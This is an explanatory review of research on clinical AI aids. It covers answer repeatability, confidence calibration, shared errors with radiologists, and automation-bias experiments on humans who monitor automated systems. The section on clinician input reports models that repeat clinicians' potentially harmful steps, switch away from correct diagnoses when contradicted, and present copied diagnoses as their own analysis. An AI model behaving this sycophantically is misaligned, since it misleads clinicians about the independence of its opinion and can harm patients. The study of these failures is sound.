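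Agreement was therefore a useful but unreliable signal in the three newer models. Taking the majority answer raised Claude's score from 46 correct cases to 52, barely changed GPT-5's, and lowered Gemini's from 70 to 68. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini tended to repeat its wrong answers, so voting could correct few of them. Collecting twenty GPT-5 answers for a vote took an average of 29 minutes per case, although about ten answers gave most of the benefit.

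*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* tested several models twice on the same 237 questions. DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer both times on 206 questions, and 192 of those answers (93%) were correct. GPT-4o gave the same answer on 166, of which 142 (86%) were correct.

In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite, that repeatability did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. Their experiment was the largest of these, with 912,000 replies from three models. They ran every case 100 times with each of five prompts. However, they tested the link with accuracy only for GPT-4, on 518 licensing questions. With four of the prompts, repeatability did not differ between right and wrong diagnoses. With the fifth, which asked the model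 to reason from associations between symptoms, signs and laboratory results, GPT-4's word choices were more stable on the cases it got right.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two studies measured different things. Han and colleagues compared the options that the models chose. Shyr and colleagues compared whole replies by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how similar the lists were. They also measured how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible next words. Two long replies can be very similar but name different diagnoses, or reach the same diagnosis by different reasoning. The replies marked right or wrong also came from an earlier study of GPT-4, not from the 100 new runs. The model may matter too, since GPT-4o, from the same generation, also showed no clear link in the ultrasound study.

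A more repeatable model can be less accurate. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, showed 13 ECGs to five models, five times each. They measured repeatability with kappa, which is 0 when answers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa (0.73) and the lowest accuracy (52%), while ERNIE 5.0 had the lowest kappa (0.03) and the highest accuracy (65%). The ranking is uncertain because the test used only 13 ECGs. Giving the most common answer every time would have scored 76%, higher than any of the models.

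Changing a question, for example by translating it, can reveal an error that repeating it does not. One question in *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* was about the volume of fluid used to flush in a dose of epinephrine (adrenaline), and each model answered it three times in English and three times in Chinese. DeepSeek was wrong every time in English and right every time in Chinese. ChatGPT was right every time in English but wrong in two of the three Chinese runs.

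Changing the prompt can also replace one systematic error with another. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested models on guidelines for preserving the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. The answers were stable, but each model tended towards either false positives or false negatives. Telling a model to answer as a dental professional shifted that tendency, sometimes for the worse.

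### How a clinician's suggestion changes the answer

In these tests the models saw only the question or the case, but a clinician who consults a chatbot may also mention what they suspect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cut off before the doctors' discussion. They tested 21 variants of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate variants.

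Each variant answered each case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's sensible next steps and list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one. In the third, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with bad ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

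The models used the expert clinician's list anyway. They named at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 66% of replies without seeing the list and in 94% after seeing it. The figure for next steps rose from 20% to 54%. GPT-4o also used notes that 28 real clinicians had written on six other cases, and the overlap in diagnoses rose from 8% to 79%.

An expert's list increased the share of replies that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every variant improved. Some of this gain came from copying, because the correct diagnosis was on the list. The flawed list reduced the share by 5.4 points on average. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

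The bad next steps could harm patients, for example by delaying the correct diagnosis or leading to unnecessary tests, invasive procedures or radiation. Clinicians rated each step by the worst harm it might do, which left 246 harmful ones. The table shows how many of these the models repeated, averaged over the 21 variants.

| Potential harm | Steps repeated in at least 1 of 20 replies | Steps repeated in more than half of replies |
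|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The right-hand column shows what would remain after a majority filter, which runs the case 20 times and keeps only steps that appear in more than half of the replies. The filter removed every potentially fatal step for ten variants, but 30% of those steps remained for GPT-4o and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B. It kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

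The filter's effect depends on how often a step recurs. A harmful step with a 20% chance of appearing in any one reply has less than a 0.1% chance of passing a vote of 20. A harmful step with an 80% chance of appearing passes 99.7% of the time, so in that case the filter is slightly worse than asking once. The drop between the columns also overstates the benefit to a clinician who would otherwise ask once, because the left-hand column includes steps that appeared in only one of the 20 replies.

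The clinician's flawed list increased Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point, so the model would probably have recommended most of the harmful steps it repeated anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34 percentage points.

Lopez and colleagues tested a simple remedy. They added a sentence in which the clinician admits to being unsure, told the model that the clinician is inexperienced, or did both. Across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the share of moderately harmful steps that recurred in most replies fell from 24% to about 1%, and the benefit of an expert's list remained. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the severe and potentially fatal steps in at least some replies.

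In a further experiment, the model first chose a diagnosis and the clinician then proposed a different one. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis in 100% of the cases where it had been wrong, but switched to a plausible wrong one in 97% of the cases where it had been right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched much less often, in about 26% and 6% of these cases respectively. Giving reasons made some models easier to mislead and others harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, abandoned a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 74% of the time when the clinician gave none.

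These figures indicate how much more confident a doctor should be in their own answer when they argue for it and a model switches to it. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be. If GPT-4o switches to the doctor's answer, the chance that the doctor is right rises from 50% to 51%. If GPT-5 with extended reasoning switches, that chance rises to 81%.

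A doctor who enters a mistaken suspicion and gets it back may think they have a second opinion, when the model has only repeated their error. The reply presents the copied diagnosis as the model's own analysis, so the doctor cannot tell from it that the diagnosis was copied. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering anything about one's own. This keeps the doctor's view from influencing the model, but the model can still influence the doctor unless the doctor has already written down a diagnosis outside the chat.

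The experiment was limited by its use of published case records, which are unusually difficult. A medical student drafted the harmful steps, though an experienced clinician reviewed them. No clinician read the replies, so the experiment did not measure how many of the harmful steps anyone would have carried out.

### Stated certainty

A clinician can also ask a model how sure it is. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 multiple-choice licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models gave a percentage confidence for every option. Their confidence in the option they chose averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

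GPT-4o did better than average, with an average confidence of 64% when right and 59% when wrong. Qwen2-7B, which answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, was slightly more confident when wrong than when right. Confidence was also a poor way to choose between models. GPT-4 was more confident than GPT-4o (84% against 63% on average) but less accurate (66% against 74%).

A model's confidence scores can match its accuracy on average and still be useless for a particular patient. If a model is right 74% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 74%, the scores are correct on average, but clinicians can't use them to tell which answers need checking.

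Newer models have improved somewhat. Han and colleagues also asked for a confidence figure with each ultrasound answer. On the first answer, the AUC for using this figure to distinguish correct from incorrect answers was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but only 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models. The figures were still misleading as estimates of accuracy. Claude's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points, and GPT-5's by 18.

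Combining confidence with repetition worked better for some models. Han and colleagues multiplied the share of the 20 answers that gave an option by the average confidence in it, so an option given 12 times with 80% average confidence scored 48. This raised Gemini's AUC to 0.83 and was the only measure that beat chance for GPT-4o. However, they devised and tested the score on the same 94 cases, so it may do less well on new ones.

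### Errors that AI and radiologists share

In the earlier studies, physicians and language models had error correlations of around 0.3 on written cases. *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a comparison for image readers, based on 3,183 breast screening exams from 2013 to 2017. The exams used digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), which builds a layered X-ray image of the breast. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles ran a commercial AI aid, Transpara 1.7.1, on the exams and compared its false positives with the radiologists'. A false positive was a flagged exam with no cancer diagnosis within a year.

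The AI and the radiologists both had false-positive rates of nearly 10%. Of the 541 exams that at least one of them wrongly flagged, 233 were false positives for the AI alone, 237 for the radiologists alone and 71 (13%) for both. Independent errors at these rates would have coincided in only about 29 exams. The correlation *ρ* is roughly 0.15, lower than for the written cases.

The AI and the radiologists also tended to make different mistakes. The AI's false alarms were most often benign calcifications (harmless specks of calcium), while the radiologists' were most often masses. Women with an AI-only false alarm were older on average than women with a radiologist-only false alarm (60 against 52), and more of them had had breast surgery (37% against 11%). Both flagged the same 71 exams, but only 49 findings matched, so in at least 22 of those exams the AI and the radiologist had marked different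 places.

The effect on testing depends on how a clinic combines the AI's reading with the radiologist's. If it recalled every woman whom either one flagged, all 541 false-positive exams would lead to further tests. Requiring both to agree would reduce that to 71, but the clinic would also miss any cancers that only one of them had flagged. The AI alone marked 932 findings, compared with 315 that only the radiologists marked. AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' concern that automation bias could then increase the workload instead of reducing it.

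The overlap between radiologists' and AI false alarms is much greater among those that lead to a biopsy. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases Proceeding to Stereotactic Biopsy* tested Transpara on tomosynthesis exams that had led to a needle biopsy. Transpara's specificity was around 25%, so it flagged about three-quarters of the exams in which the biopsy found no cancer. A radiologist who consulted it about these exams would usually have received support for doing the biopsy.

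Results for missed cancers are again more favourable. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a study from an Australian programme, included 12 cancers found between screening rounds. Expert reviewers judged that radiologists had missed visible signs in five of them, and Transpara gave all five its highest risk score. Five cases are very few, but the result fits the earlier evidence from mammography.

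### Whether models recommend too many tests

Early language models seemed inclined to recommend too much care. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) used notes from 10,000 emergency department visits to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo whether each patient needed admission to hospital, a scan or antibiotics. Both models tended to be overly cautious. On average, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 8% lower than a resident physician's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 24% lower. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would order an unnecessary scan.

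A later study, *Evaluating large language models as clinical laboratory test recommenders* (Zayed, Frans and Delvaux, 2025), found the opposite tendency. Zayed and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose laboratory tests for 15 invented patients in general practice and emergency care. Panels of three clinicians and a laboratory specialist had agreed on which tests were essential, useful in some circumstances or unnecessary. GPT-4o received each case ten times with each of two prompts, one of which included an instruction to reason step by step.

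For every 100 tests that the experts wanted, GPT-4o with the plain prompt ordered about 51 of them and 24 others. The step-by-step prompt reduced the unnecessary tests to 9, but GPT-4o then ordered only 41 of the tests the experts wanted. With either prompt, it missed more tests than it added. Many of the missed tests belonged to a standard blood panel that doctors usually order as a set. The hospital's menu listed them only individually, so Zayed and colleagues think such omissions would be unlikely in practice.

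Not all of the extra tests were clearly wasteful. In 44% of the instances where GPT-4o recommended a test outside the agreed list, at least one expert had chosen the same test before the panel discussed the case. Tests with some expert support appeared in about seven runs each, and those without in about four. An extra test that recurred often was therefore more likely to be one that a competent doctor might also order, but many unsupported tests also recurred several times.

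GPT-4o's orders were also more alike from run to run than the experts' were from person to person. The researchers compared pairs of lists by dividing the number of tests on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 62% to 67% for the model's repeated lists and 41% for lists from different experts. An aid like this could make ordering more uniform across a hospital. That would reduce waste if its list were good, but any unnecessary tests on it would be repeated for every similar patient. Because the patients were invented, Zayed and colleagues could measure only agreement with a panel, not whether an extra test would have found anything or started a test cascade.

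## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automated aids

A model's repeated error is less likely to reach a patient if someone checks its output closely. Psychologists were measuring this kind of checking by the early 1990s, mostly with volunteers at desktop flight simulators. A simulator lets experimenters choose when an aid fails and count how many failures people catch.

### Steady and varying reliability

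*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with a total of 40 people. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, managed an aircraft's fuel, and supervised a computer routine that monitored the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report for the US Navy, describes the procedure for 24 adults, who were probably the participants in the first experiment.

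A gauge drifted out of range sixteen times every ten minutes. Normally the computer detected the drift, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press the right key. The experimenters told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

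The computer's reliability stayed constant for some participants. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of this group, and 9 for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. Average reliability was about 72% in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of constant reliability.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the group with varying reliability caught significantly more of the computer's failures. It was catching over 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), gives overall detection rates of 82% for varying reliability and 33% for constant reliability. If those rates held at both reliability levels, person and computer together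 missed about 5% of all faults in the varying condition and 19% in the constant one.

The Navy report rules out several other explanations. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand, and they responded equally fast and did equally well at tracking and fuel management. Surprisingly, people whose computer always caught 9 faults in 16 were no better at spotting its failures than people whose computer always caught 14, although they had far more failures to learn from. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between these two conditions.

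The experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

Constant reliability had this effect only when participants had other tasks to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant.

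Sixteen faults in ten minutes is far more than any pilot would meet, and most of these participants were not pilots. Lee and See (2004) report in their review, *Trust in Automation*, that later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults gave the same result. People also monitored the aid poorly in simulations with realistic levels of reliability, where it failed only once in three sessions, and their monitoring declined as they gained experience with the system.

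In these experiments, "constant" refers to how often the computer failed. The results show that people check a computer less when its failure rate is steady. They do not show that people overlook systematic errors more often than random ones, because no experiment compared a computer that always missed the same kind of fault with one that missed faults at random.

### Performance with and without an aid

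Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not, whereas all of Parasuraman's participants had an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computer that prompted them about each event and told them what to do.

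The flights contained 100 events. For the students with the aid, the prompt was correct on 88 events, missing on six and wrong on six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could detect every error by looking at another part of the screen. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The third-row figure for students without the aid was calculated by subtraction.

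| Aid's output | Number of events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts (commission errors). Only one of them followed none of the six wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

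The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had been wrong on more than about 20% of events, assuming that every event matters equally. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid performed better, but this is true only of the events that the aid got wrong, not of the total.

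On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who guessed lower tended to make fewer errors. Both kinds of error were more common among students who thought the aid made them more accurate, and among those who felt it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map.

Professional pilots have made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would reveal a real fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to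 leave the engine running.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work as pilot and co-pilot. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to do. Pairs followed as many wrong prompts and missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. Neither an instruction to verify every prompt nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the wrong prompts they followed from 3.8 of 6 to 2.6, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

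### Faults that stay the same

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) came closer to testing a systematic error. Six engineering students ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They could set the rate of a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated how much they trusted the pump.

The pump worked in one of three ways, which Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis that repeated the experiment. The pump delivered exactly what the operator requested, always 10% more, or an amount that varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. The mean squared error of the constant fault was 25 times that of the random fault. But the students in Muir and Moray's experiment trusted the exact pump most, the pump with the constant fault next, and the pump with the random fault least.

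Their preference makes sense if they had worked out the constant fault, because they could then correct for it by requesting less milk. Lee and See conclude from this and similar studies that when a fault persists, trust falls until operators understand the fault and learn to allow for it. They also conclude that people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

People can allow for a fault only if they notice it, and Lee's participants often did not identify it. Lee rebuilt the plant and ran the experiment twice, with 12 Japanese students each time. In the first group, nine of the 12 students realised that something was wrong but could not tell whether the error was in the pump or in the display of its rate. Both groups produced less usable milk with the constant fault than with the random one, but neither group's trust differed significantly between the three kinds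 of pump. Lee points out that the constant fault was also the larger one, which may explain the lost milk.

Trust fell significantly when the display was wrong about the rate by a varying amount, but not when it always showed a rate 10% too high. This weakly supports the idea that people find a constant error easier to tolerate or harder to notice. The original ranking of the pumps is less reliable, because it came from six people, and FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the published repeat of the experiment as a failed replication.

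Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output. Visible minor errors may therefore make an aid safer by keeping people alert. People get no such reminder when an aid's only fault is constant and hidden.

### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey explain these results by how people divide their attention. The joystick task needed constant correction, and neglect showed immediately. The gauges seldom needed correction because the computer usually handled them. A busy person therefore shifts attention from the gauges to the joystick, and every check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile. This would explain why the computer's steadiness made no difference when monitoring was the only task. *Complacency and bias in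 human use of automation* finds complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

Missed failures make the problem worse because people learn nothing from them. In the gauge experiment, a fault that neither the computer nor the participant caught disappeared after ten seconds, with no signal that anything had gone wrong. To the participant, a missed failure therefore looked the same as a period when the computer made no errors. Clinicians are in a similar position when nobody tells them the patient's eventual diagnosis.

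The account also covers commission errors, because someone who follows a wrong prompt may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without taking in the reading. Researchers have since used eye-tracking to study where radiologists look when an aid marks their mammograms. Attention is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the nurse who gave diltiazem instead of Dilantin had noticed the conflict with the medication record but trusted the screen.

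Moray objected that "complacency" can be an unfair word. Checking takes time from other work, so it may be sensible to check a reliable aid only occasionally and accept that some failures will be missed. This objection has some force for the Navy experiment, where the experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel while the computer monitored the gauges. However, the group whose aid varied in reliability had the same instructions, caught far more failures and did no worse at the other two tasks. Closer checking would therefore have done little measurable harm to the constant-reliability group's performance on those tasks.

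### From the simulator to the clinic

The workload findings probably apply best to clinicians who do several things at once. An emergency doctor who consults an aid between interruptions resembles the participants with three tasks. A radiologist reading one scan in a quiet room is closer to those who only monitored and caught nearly everything, although a long list of scans and too little time could remove that advantage.

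The computer in the gauge experiment missed between an eighth and almost half of all faults. The hypothetical aid in the earlier table failed much less often, missing two sick people among 1,000 patients. The experiments with rare failures suggest that clinicians would be no better at catching them. But when failures are rare, checking only occasionally is easier to defend, because almost every check of a cleared patient would find nothing wrong.

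Students in Skitka's experiment could check the aid against a gauge they knew to be accurate. A clinician may have only an ambiguous image and an incomplete history to check it against. Agreeing with wrong advice is more reasonable then, so the laboratory rates of commission error are a poor guide to how often clinicians show automation bias.

None of these experiments put a real aircraft or patient at risk, and many of the participants were students earning course credit. People might be more careful when the stakes are higher. The pilots who shut down a working engine had strong professional reasons to take the simulation seriously, but they also knew that no lives were at risk.

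Lyell and colleagues applied the design to medicine in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). Medical students prescribed drugs for invented patients on a simulated hospital system, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. Students overlooked fewer prescribing errors with correct alerts than with no alerts, and more with incorrect alerts. They also often accepted false alarms about safe prescriptions. Interruptions and more complicated cases did not measurably change automation bias. This fits poorly with the attention account, since both should have left students less attention for checking.

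## Experiments with clinicians who read images

Researchers have also tested practising clinicians on tasks from their own work, such as reading scans and tissue samples. In these experiments, called reader studies, radiologists, pathologists or other doctors interpret old images for which the researchers know the correct answers.

### How a reader study works

Researchers choose images of patients for whom they have a reference standard and ask clinicians to interpret them much as they would at work, but the answers don't affect any patients. Disease and AI errors are usually far more common in the test sets than in ordinary work, because a set with ordinary proportions would need thousands of images to include enough of either.

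Some researchers plant wrong advice by making up an answer and presenting it as the output of an AI system, which lets them decide how often the advice is wrong and in which direction. Others run a real system and pick cases that it got wrong. These natural errors are more realistic, but they tend to occur on difficult images that readers might get wrong anyway.

Some studies compare readers' accuracy on cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice. The difference includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. If readers are right 60% of the time unaided, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice, the difference is 40 percentage points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 20.

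Other studies have each reader interpret the same case with and without the aid, a few weeks apart so that their memory of the image fades. If half the readers start with the aid and half without it, this design measures how much wrong advice worsens their readings. If everyone starts unaided, practice or a change in caution between the sessions can look like an effect of the aid.

### Wrong answers on the screen

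In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A simulated AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

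The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category in 80% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for the moderately experienced group, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced. The three groups averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Dratsch told RSNA that the effect on highly experienced radiologists was a surprise (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*).

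Nobody read these mammograms without the advice, so the study doesn't measure how many of the errors the advice caused. The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. If the percentages above apply to those 40 cases, the most experienced radiologists were right on about 71% of them and the least experienced on about 62%, which is lower than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

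They were also significantly more likely than the other groups to follow a suggested category that was too high, which can lead to extra imaging or a biopsy. Sánchez accepts the study as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much accuracy they would lose in routine screening, because the system was simulated and erred far more often than products in use.

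The radiologists may have followed the suggestions because they came from a computer, or they might have followed the same advice from a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *Do as AI say*. They gave eight chest X-rays with short case histories to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with a list of findings and a diagnosis. The diagnosis was right for six cases and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist called Dr S. Johnson.

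Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points less accurate. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the same advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were about as likely to follow it.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong diagnoses, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected both. Two cases are too few to tell whether some doctors are prone to follow bad advice and others are not. The radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses overall. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each one, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both, which is close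 to the observed 28% for each.

Wrong advice made a particularly large difference on two X-rays that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Doctors who don't know to check these areas will also have trouble noticing that the advice is wrong.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested radiologists with errors that AI software had actually made, and also recorded which tests they recommended. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial product, mdbrain version 4. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. The researchers first showed the radiologists five examples of correct marks, then told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

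Three of the nine were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Without the AI, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the harmless features, and recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 9. With the AI, they were certain in 7 and recommended a scan in 21. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way, and recommended slightly fewer MRI scans with the AI (6 instead of 8).

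The software also increased the share of real aneurysms that the residents found from 69% to 100%. Their extra MRI scans would not have benefited these patients, but a resident who cannot tell a vessel loop from an aneurysm may have a good reason to ask for another scan. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. The reference standard was the agreement of two senior neuroradiologists, since only one patient had undergone the more definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries after an injection of dye.

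### Cancers that the aid does not mark

A radiologist can dismiss a false mark by looking closely at one place, but if the software misses a cancer, nothing on the screen shows where to look. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with software from Lunit, while a camera tracked their eyes. The software marked any area it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

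The researchers included many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 healthy women, while correctly marking 26 cancers and clearing 6 healthy women. For the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six.

Readers did better with the AI on the healthy women it had wrongly marked. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers dismissed many of the false marks but would still have recalled most of these women for more tests. One reason may be that a low suspicion score on a suspicious-looking area reassured them. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software put three marks on a normal mammogram but scored them only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall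 the woman when they read unaided, but only two did after seeing the marks.

Both results could also have occurred if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second session. Recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by 18 for the falsely marked healthy women. The larger fall for the missed cancers suggests that the lack of a mark mattered, but confirming this would require a comparison group that read the mammograms unaided both times.

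Eye-tracking gives some support for automation bias. On cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. On false marks, the average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as finding that correct AI output did not change how readers looked at the images. The changes in pause rate and length are small, about 6% and 4%, and seem unlikely to explain on their own why readers found so many fewer cancers.

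In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of whom had cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. Concentrating on suspicious areas saves effort when the AI has marked the cancer, but it could make a radiologist overlook a cancer elsewhere.

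The net effect on cancer detection depends on how often the AI misses cancers. Suppose it marks 90% of them, and readers' sensitivity for the other 10% falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib's experiment. This would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, but a gain of about 3.6 points on the cancers the AI marks would offset the loss. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study from July 2026, published a week after Taib's, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

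### A model with a systematic error

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested systematic errors directly. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the airways and lungs) was to be a cause.

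The clinicians assessed two patients without AI. They then saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for three others. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map that explained each prediction by colouring the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

Without AI, clinicians made the correct judgement 73.0% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with each model.

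| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions alone lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). With three judgements per patient, this is about one extra wrong judgement for every three patients. At these rates, a model otherwise as good as the standard one would do more harm than good if its bias affected more than about 20% of patients. Skitka's flight-simulator aid had a similar break-even point.

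Heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased models by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the age-biased model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as the low bone density common in old age. Bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, so the heat maps should have made the bias easy to spot, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

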